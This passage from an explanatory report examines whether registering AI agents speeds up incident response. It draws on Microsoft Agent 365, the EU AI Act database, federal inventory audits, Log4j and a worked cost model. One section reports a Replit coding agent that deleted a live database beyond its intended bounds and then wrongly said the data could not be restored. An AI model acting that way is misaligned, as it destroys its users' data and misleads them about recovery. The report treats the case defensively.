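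How Microsoft's tools handle an agent they don't recognise depends on where it runs. On Windows devices, the tools look for particular products, beginning with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. Administrators can see which devices have it and apply a policy that blocks the common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to add other products, including the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July, local agents also appeared in the main registry. A search for known products could easily miss a program that an employee wrote herself.

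Agents on other companies' platforms can enter the registry through a synchronisation feature, which first supported Amazon's and Google's agent-building services. Microsoft (2026) planned to make it generally available in July. An administrator must first connect the outside platform, so accounts unknown to IT will not be included.

In the 2025 announcement, Microsoft also said that administrators could quarantine unsanctioned agents. Microsoft's *Agent registry collections* describes quarantine as membership of a group whose agents can't discover other agents or users. According to the same page, these groups control which agents others can find, while a separate system controls who can sign in and open data. A quarantined agent could presumably keep using a database login it already had, so responders should check whether its credentials still work.

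The quarantine feature belonged to an earlier version of the registry. Microsoft began retiring that version's administration pages on 1 May 2026, and customers who had registered agents through the old API had to register them again. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* said that retiring the pages would not change how agents worked. But a summary of a later notice, Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), warned that agents not re-registered by 15 June would stop working. If the warning was right, registration was enforced for those agents, and a missed deadline could have caused an outage that looked like an incident.

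Agent 365 would probably have missed the analyst's agent. The agent ran on a rented server instead of a Windows device, called an outside vendor directly, and logged in with an account that existed before the agent did. Microsoft's network controls can help identify unapproved AI use, but in May they covered employees' devices and agents built with one of Microsoft's own tools. The company would have had to find the agent through the service account or the bill, then register it by hand.

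### Public registers and the EU database

An internal register helps a company control its own agents, while a public register lets regulators and ordinary people see what kinds of AI system are in use and who is responsible for them. The EU AI Act provides for a public database, which contains different information from a company's register because of this difference in purpose.

| | Internal register | EU database |
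|---|---|---|
| One entry for | Each running agent | Each AI system that a provider offers, and each use by a public authority |
| Who registers | Anyone who wants credentials for an agent | Providers of listed high-risk systems, and deployers that are public authorities |
| Whom to contact | Somebody who can stop the agent | The provider, or the public authority that uses the system |
| Credentials, logs and stop procedure | Included | Not required |
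| Who can read it | Staff who need it | The public, apart from restricted sections |

The entries on the EU database are based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must also register systems that they have concluded are exempt from the high-risk class. Law enforcement, migration and border control systems go in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead.

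A provider's entry includes contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the information it uses, the countries where it is available and, in most cases, instructions for use. This could help someone who knows which product harmed them but not whom to contact. Adding the fields an incident responder needs, such as an agent's logins and shutdown steps, would be unwise because publishing them would also help attackers.

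*Article 71* requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the EU's high-risk AI database with the member states. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission had postponed the database to the second half of 2027, so nobody can look up an agent in it yet. He also noted that the Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the high-risk rules, did not delay the separate article containing the duty to register. Companies may therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026 in a database that did not exist, although a company could argue that the rules for standalone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

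A finished database still wouldn't identify a running agent, because its entries describe products. Suppose a supplier sells a recruitment agent to 400 private employers, and each runs five copies. The database would contain one entry for all 2,000 copies. The employers wouldn't have to add their own entries, because only public authorities have that duty. If one copy began sending applicants' files to the wrong people, the entry would identify the supplier but not which employer ran that copy, which login it used or who could stop it.

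The status field has the same limitation. It records whether the product is on the market or in service, so it would not change if one employer switched off its copies. A public authority's entry in the EU database is more specific because it names the deployer and links to the provider's entry, but it covers a use of the system, not each agent. Microsoft, by contrast, gives each agent its own identity, which it compares to the number a factory stamps on each car.

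The analyst's agent is probably not high-risk, so the file-storage provider would find nothing in the database about the agent that uploaded files at 02:14.

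## How far registration would shorten a response

With a good register, the company in the 02:00 case could have stopped the export in minutes instead of six hours, but only if the record was accurate, the owner answered the phone and the responder knew where to look. Audits of existing registers suggest that many would fail at least one of these conditions.

### The 02:00 export with a register

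Suppose the company had registered the analyst's agent, given it its own login and made the department head its owner when the analyst resigned. The alert at 02:00 would then show a login that only the agent uses, along with the agent's record number. The responder would find the department head's night-time phone number in the record and reach her by 02:15, without having to call the owners of three scripts or have anyone trace network traffic.

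The original figures were a 30% chance that the export is harmful, $20,000 of harm an hour and a $30,000 cost for a mistaken stop. With those figures, the average cost of waiting for the owner falls from $36,000 to

0.3 × $20,000 × 0.25 = $1,500.

Stopping first still costs $21,000 on average, so the responder should now ask first. Stopping first would be better only if she were at least 86% sure that the export was harmful, compared with 20% before.

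A less complete register would still help.

| What the company has | Time to reach somebody with authority | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 6 hours | $36,000 |
| An old record that names the analyst and her department | About 3 hours | $18,000 |
| A current record, but a shared login | Up to 70 minutes | Up to $7,000 |
| A current record and a separate login | 15 minutes | $1,500 |

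The old record would save the responder the three hours of ruling out scripts and tracing traffic, but she would still need three more hours to find out who had replaced the analyst. With a shared login, she would have to call four owners, and the slowest might take 70 minutes to call back, as in the original case.

Other fields in the record could change her decision again. The agent's stated purpose excludes transfers outside the company, so after reading it she would probably put the chance of harm well above 30%. At 90%, waiting would cost $4,500 and stopping $3,000. If the agent has its own login, disabling that login stops only the weekly summaries. If late summaries cost the company $500, stopping first would cost $350 on average even at the original 30%. In that case, she should disable the login immediately and call the owner afterwards.

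The fall from $36,000 to $1,500 also overstates the register's value, because a responder without one could block the storage address instead of waiting, at an average cost of $9,300. Compared with blocking, reaching the owner quickly saves $7,800 per alert. If registration cost $200 a year for each of 500 agents, the company would need about 13 such alerts a year to recover the money through faster responses, not counting any incidents that registration prevents.

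The separate login would also show whether the agent contacted the three disputed systems. The agent affected 2 to 6 systems if it contacted none of them, and 5 to 9 if it contacted all three. The four systems without logs would still be in doubt unless the company, as a condition of registration, had issued logins only for systems that kept logs. Limiting the login to the permitted systems would help even more, because the agent could then have opened the other systems only with a password it had found elsewhere.

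### The case for registration

The argument that registration shortens a response depends on four premises:

1. Records are complete, so the agent has one.
2. They are current.
3. Responders can reach them during an incident.
4. Somebody with authority acts on them.

All four have to hold in the same incident. If each held 80% of the time and they were independent, all four would hold together only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If the response took 15 minutes in those cases and six hours in the rest, the average would be

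0.41 × 0.25 + 0.59 × 6 = 3.6 hours.

The register would therefore cut the time by about 40%. The actual reduction could be larger, since a company that keeps complete records is also more likely to keep them current.

US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses for several years, and auditors have checked some of these inventories. Each entry describes a use of AI, such as choosing which tax returns to examine, and many are not agents. The inventories rely on staff to report what they use. The audits are therefore better evidence about voluntary or poorly enforced lists than about a register that controls which agents get a login.

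### Missing and late entries in federal inventories

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined inventories from fiscal year 2022, in which 20 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they listed. Two listed systems that they later decided were not AI. Those inventories were an early attempt, but some agencies started much later. The Small Business Administration published none of its required inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk, and it released its first public one in March 2026.

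GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, though some of these would matter little in an incident. For example, more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, which a responder doesn't need to know. Other gaps would matter more. Nearly 10% of the uses lacked a status or stage of development, so a responder might assume that a running system was still in development. At least 10% left out a business unit that was involved, so she might call the wrong team.

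The IRS list also omitted some uses of AI altogether. ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI without the responsible officials' knowledge. The list was also missing several tools that help investigators build criminal cases, which officials said were contracted too. The IRS has since started adding entries for ID.me. These cases resemble the customer-service package that gained an agent in an update.

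Entries often arrived late. The IRS had begun 43 of its AI uses before August 2022 but didn't list them until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it started work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, and it listed the tool 31 months later, in June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to include.

Staff cuts in 2025 made the list harder to maintain. The IRS suspended its quality reviews, and officials said the remaining staff could find it harder to tell which projects were active, paused or cancelled. This is a serious weakness for a register of agents, because a wave of departures can leave many agents without owners just as the company loses the people who would have updated their records.

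The Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked staff once a year to report their AI uses. In the inspection report *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the department's Office of Inspector General said it could not verify that the resulting list of 82 operational uses was complete or accurate. A yearly survey is a particularly poor way to track agents, because if staff report only what is running on the day of the survey, an agent that runs for three months has a one in four chance of appearing.

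USDA also had a rule much like registration. Every system needed an official authorisation before it could operate, but 73 of the 82 AI uses started without one. Nothing seems to have stopped these systems from starting, so the inspection can't show how well a technical control that blocked them would work.

### Finding the records and acting on them

USDA's regulations require staff to keep authorisation documents in a central security tool. The same 73 uses were missing from it, and two of the other nine lacked required documents. A responder who searched the tool would have found the required documents for seven of the 82 uses, even though the department had a list of all 82 elsewhere. USDA OIG doesn't report whether responders would consult the tool or the list. The department told inspectors it was exploring a way for the tool to flag systems that use AI.

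The response to the Log4j flaw gives some idea of how missing inventories hamper a response. Log4j is a free component that records what Java programs do, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. When a serious flaw in it became public in December 2021, many organisations didn't know which of their systems contained Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The review found that the most effective responders understood where they used Log4j. They also had technical resources and established ways of managing their systems, assessing risk and mobilising staff.

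One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. This figure covers the whole response, so it doesn't measure the time a list would have saved. Even an organisation with a perfect list would have had to install the upgrades, which risked disrupting its operations.

Some organisations already used software bills of materials, which list a program's components and should have helped them find Log4j. The board spoke to groups representing such organisations, and none reported having used the lists that way. It pointed to inconsistent descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation. A register of agents could fail in the same way if each department described logins differently and nobody could search for the account name in an alert.

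Israel's national cyber agency had a comprehensive database of systems, which it combined with scans and data from internet providers. But its representatives attributed their quick repairs to having the right people in the right place with the right resources. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends accurate inventories. Its evidence supports them as part of a capable response but doesn't separate their effect from that of good staff.

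Responding to the Log4j vulnerability also required a more complete list than most agent incidents do, because defenders had to find every copy of the flawed component. A responder to an agent incident usually needs the record of only one agent. A register that covers 80% of agents would be useful in about 80% of incidents, if unregistered agents are no more likely to cause incidents than registered ones. They may well be more likely to, because nobody has reviewed their access.

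Finding the right record doesn't ensure that anybody will act on it. If the department head answered at 02:15 but wanted to wait until morning, the company would lose most of the time registration had saved. The register could therefore include a deadline for the owner's decision, after which the duty responder may decide alone.

### Agents that belong to another organisation

A register at Hugging Face would have contained nothing about OpenAI's agents, and Hugging Face couldn't consult OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI already knew about its own test, so a record of the test's purpose and owner wouldn't by itself have alerted anyone to the intrusion.

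A register can still help an outside victim who has found the operator. If a company publishes an address for complaints about its agents and somebody reads the messages at night, staff can look up the login or server in a complaint and call the owner. This would shorten the time between a complaint and a shutdown. Chocron and colleagues designed their tracing protocol to work "without universal pre-registration" for cases where the victim doesn't know where to complain. The objection is therefore mostly correct, and companies shouldn't expect their own registers to protect them from other people's agents.

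### Harm that is over before anyone can call

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it exceeded its intended bounds and deleted data from a live database. Lemkin was working with the agent himself, so nobody had to search for the person in charge. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a public statement, which NDTV reproduces.

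A quick phone call can't prevent harm like this. Registration could help only by limiting access beforehand, for example by refusing an agent a login to live data while it is still in development. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's own remedies included automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything, all of which Replit could introduce without a register. A company that enforces access limits through registration should credit the limits for any harm they prevent, since an accurate record alone would have left Lemkin's data just as exposed.

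A record might have been more useful after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the restoration had worked. If the register includes a restore procedure that staff have tested, the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what is recoverable. This would shorten recovery but not the time to containment.

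### Staff who avoid the process

If approval takes weeks, an employee with a deadline may run an agent under her own login instead. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that unknown agents tend to turn up in the same tools that staff use to build legitimate ones. This fits the idea that staff are avoiding approval, but many may not realise that they need to register what they have built. The survey doesn't establish whether companies with stricter rules have more unknown agents.

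A company can reduce the temptation by asking for less information. After its staff cuts, the IRS accepted entries with little more than a name, points of contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. GAO treats this as a weakness. That is fair for an inventory that also supports oversight, but a responder may need a working phone number more than anything else in the record.

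Suppose a short form gets 90 of a company's 100 agents onto the register and lets responders reach an owner in 30 minutes. A long form gets only 60 agents registered, but its extra detail cuts the time to 15 minutes. If finding the owner of an unregistered agent takes six hours, and every agent is equally likely to cause an incident, the average times are:

- Short form: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05 hours
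- Long form: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.55 hours

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why registering more agents can matter more than recording more about each one. The company could issue logins automatically for low-risk agents and keep the full review for those that need customer data or can make payments. Using a short form for every agent would be a mistake, because the company most needs to check the limits of the agents with the most access.

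### What an attacker could learn

A register shows which agents have valuable access and who can approve changes to them. An attacker who read it could choose the best login to steal, or phone the help desk pretending to be an agent's owner.

Secrecy can also make a register less complete. Criminal investigators at the IRS told GAO that they might have left out some tools because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggests a high-level entry in the main inventory, with the details in a separate, restricted list. A company could do the same for its most sensitive agents.

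However, the restrictions must not keep out the responder at 02:00. She needs immediate emergency access to the full record, with each use logged and a manager notified. She also needs a copy she can read if the login system is down. With those arrangements, the extra risk seems acceptable, since an intruder who controls the login system can already see most of the permissions there.

### A direct test

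A company could measure the effect of registration by running drills. It would create ten harmless agents that copy dummy records, give each its own login with the same permissions, and register five chosen at random. Over several months it would trigger an alert for each agent, in random order and at different times of day, without warning the staff on duty.

For each drill, the company would record how long each step of the response took. It should also check whether the responder correctly identified the systems the agent had used, and count any other programs she stopped by mistake.

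Even ten drills, five with registered agents and five with unregistered ones, could reveal a large effect. There are 252 ways to choose five agents out of ten, so if registration made no difference, the chance that the five registered agents would be the five stopped fastest is 1 in 252. Repeating the drills with shared logins would show how much of the benefit comes from the record and how much from the separate login.

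The drills would test new records, so the company should also check its existing ones. It could pick 20 agents at random from its inventory, look for each one in the register and call the listed owners at night. The share of owners who answer and know how to stop their agent would measure the register better than the number of entries. Neither the drills nor this check would measure the time before an alert, which accounted for much of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases.

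It is unclear whether anyone has compared response times with and without a register. The federal audits examined what the inventories contained, and the Log4j review relied on interviews and requests for information, so neither made that comparison. Auditors tend to assume the benefit. When the Justice Department's inspector general announced an audit of inventories at three parts of the department, it stated that the department's ability to protect its unclassified systems depends on a complete and accurate inventory (DOJ OIG, 2026).

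Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident, could test how far registration would shorten a response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is setting up a community on incident management whose work could include such exercises. The organisers could give half the teams a register of agents and compare how long teams with and without it take to decide whom to call and what to stop.
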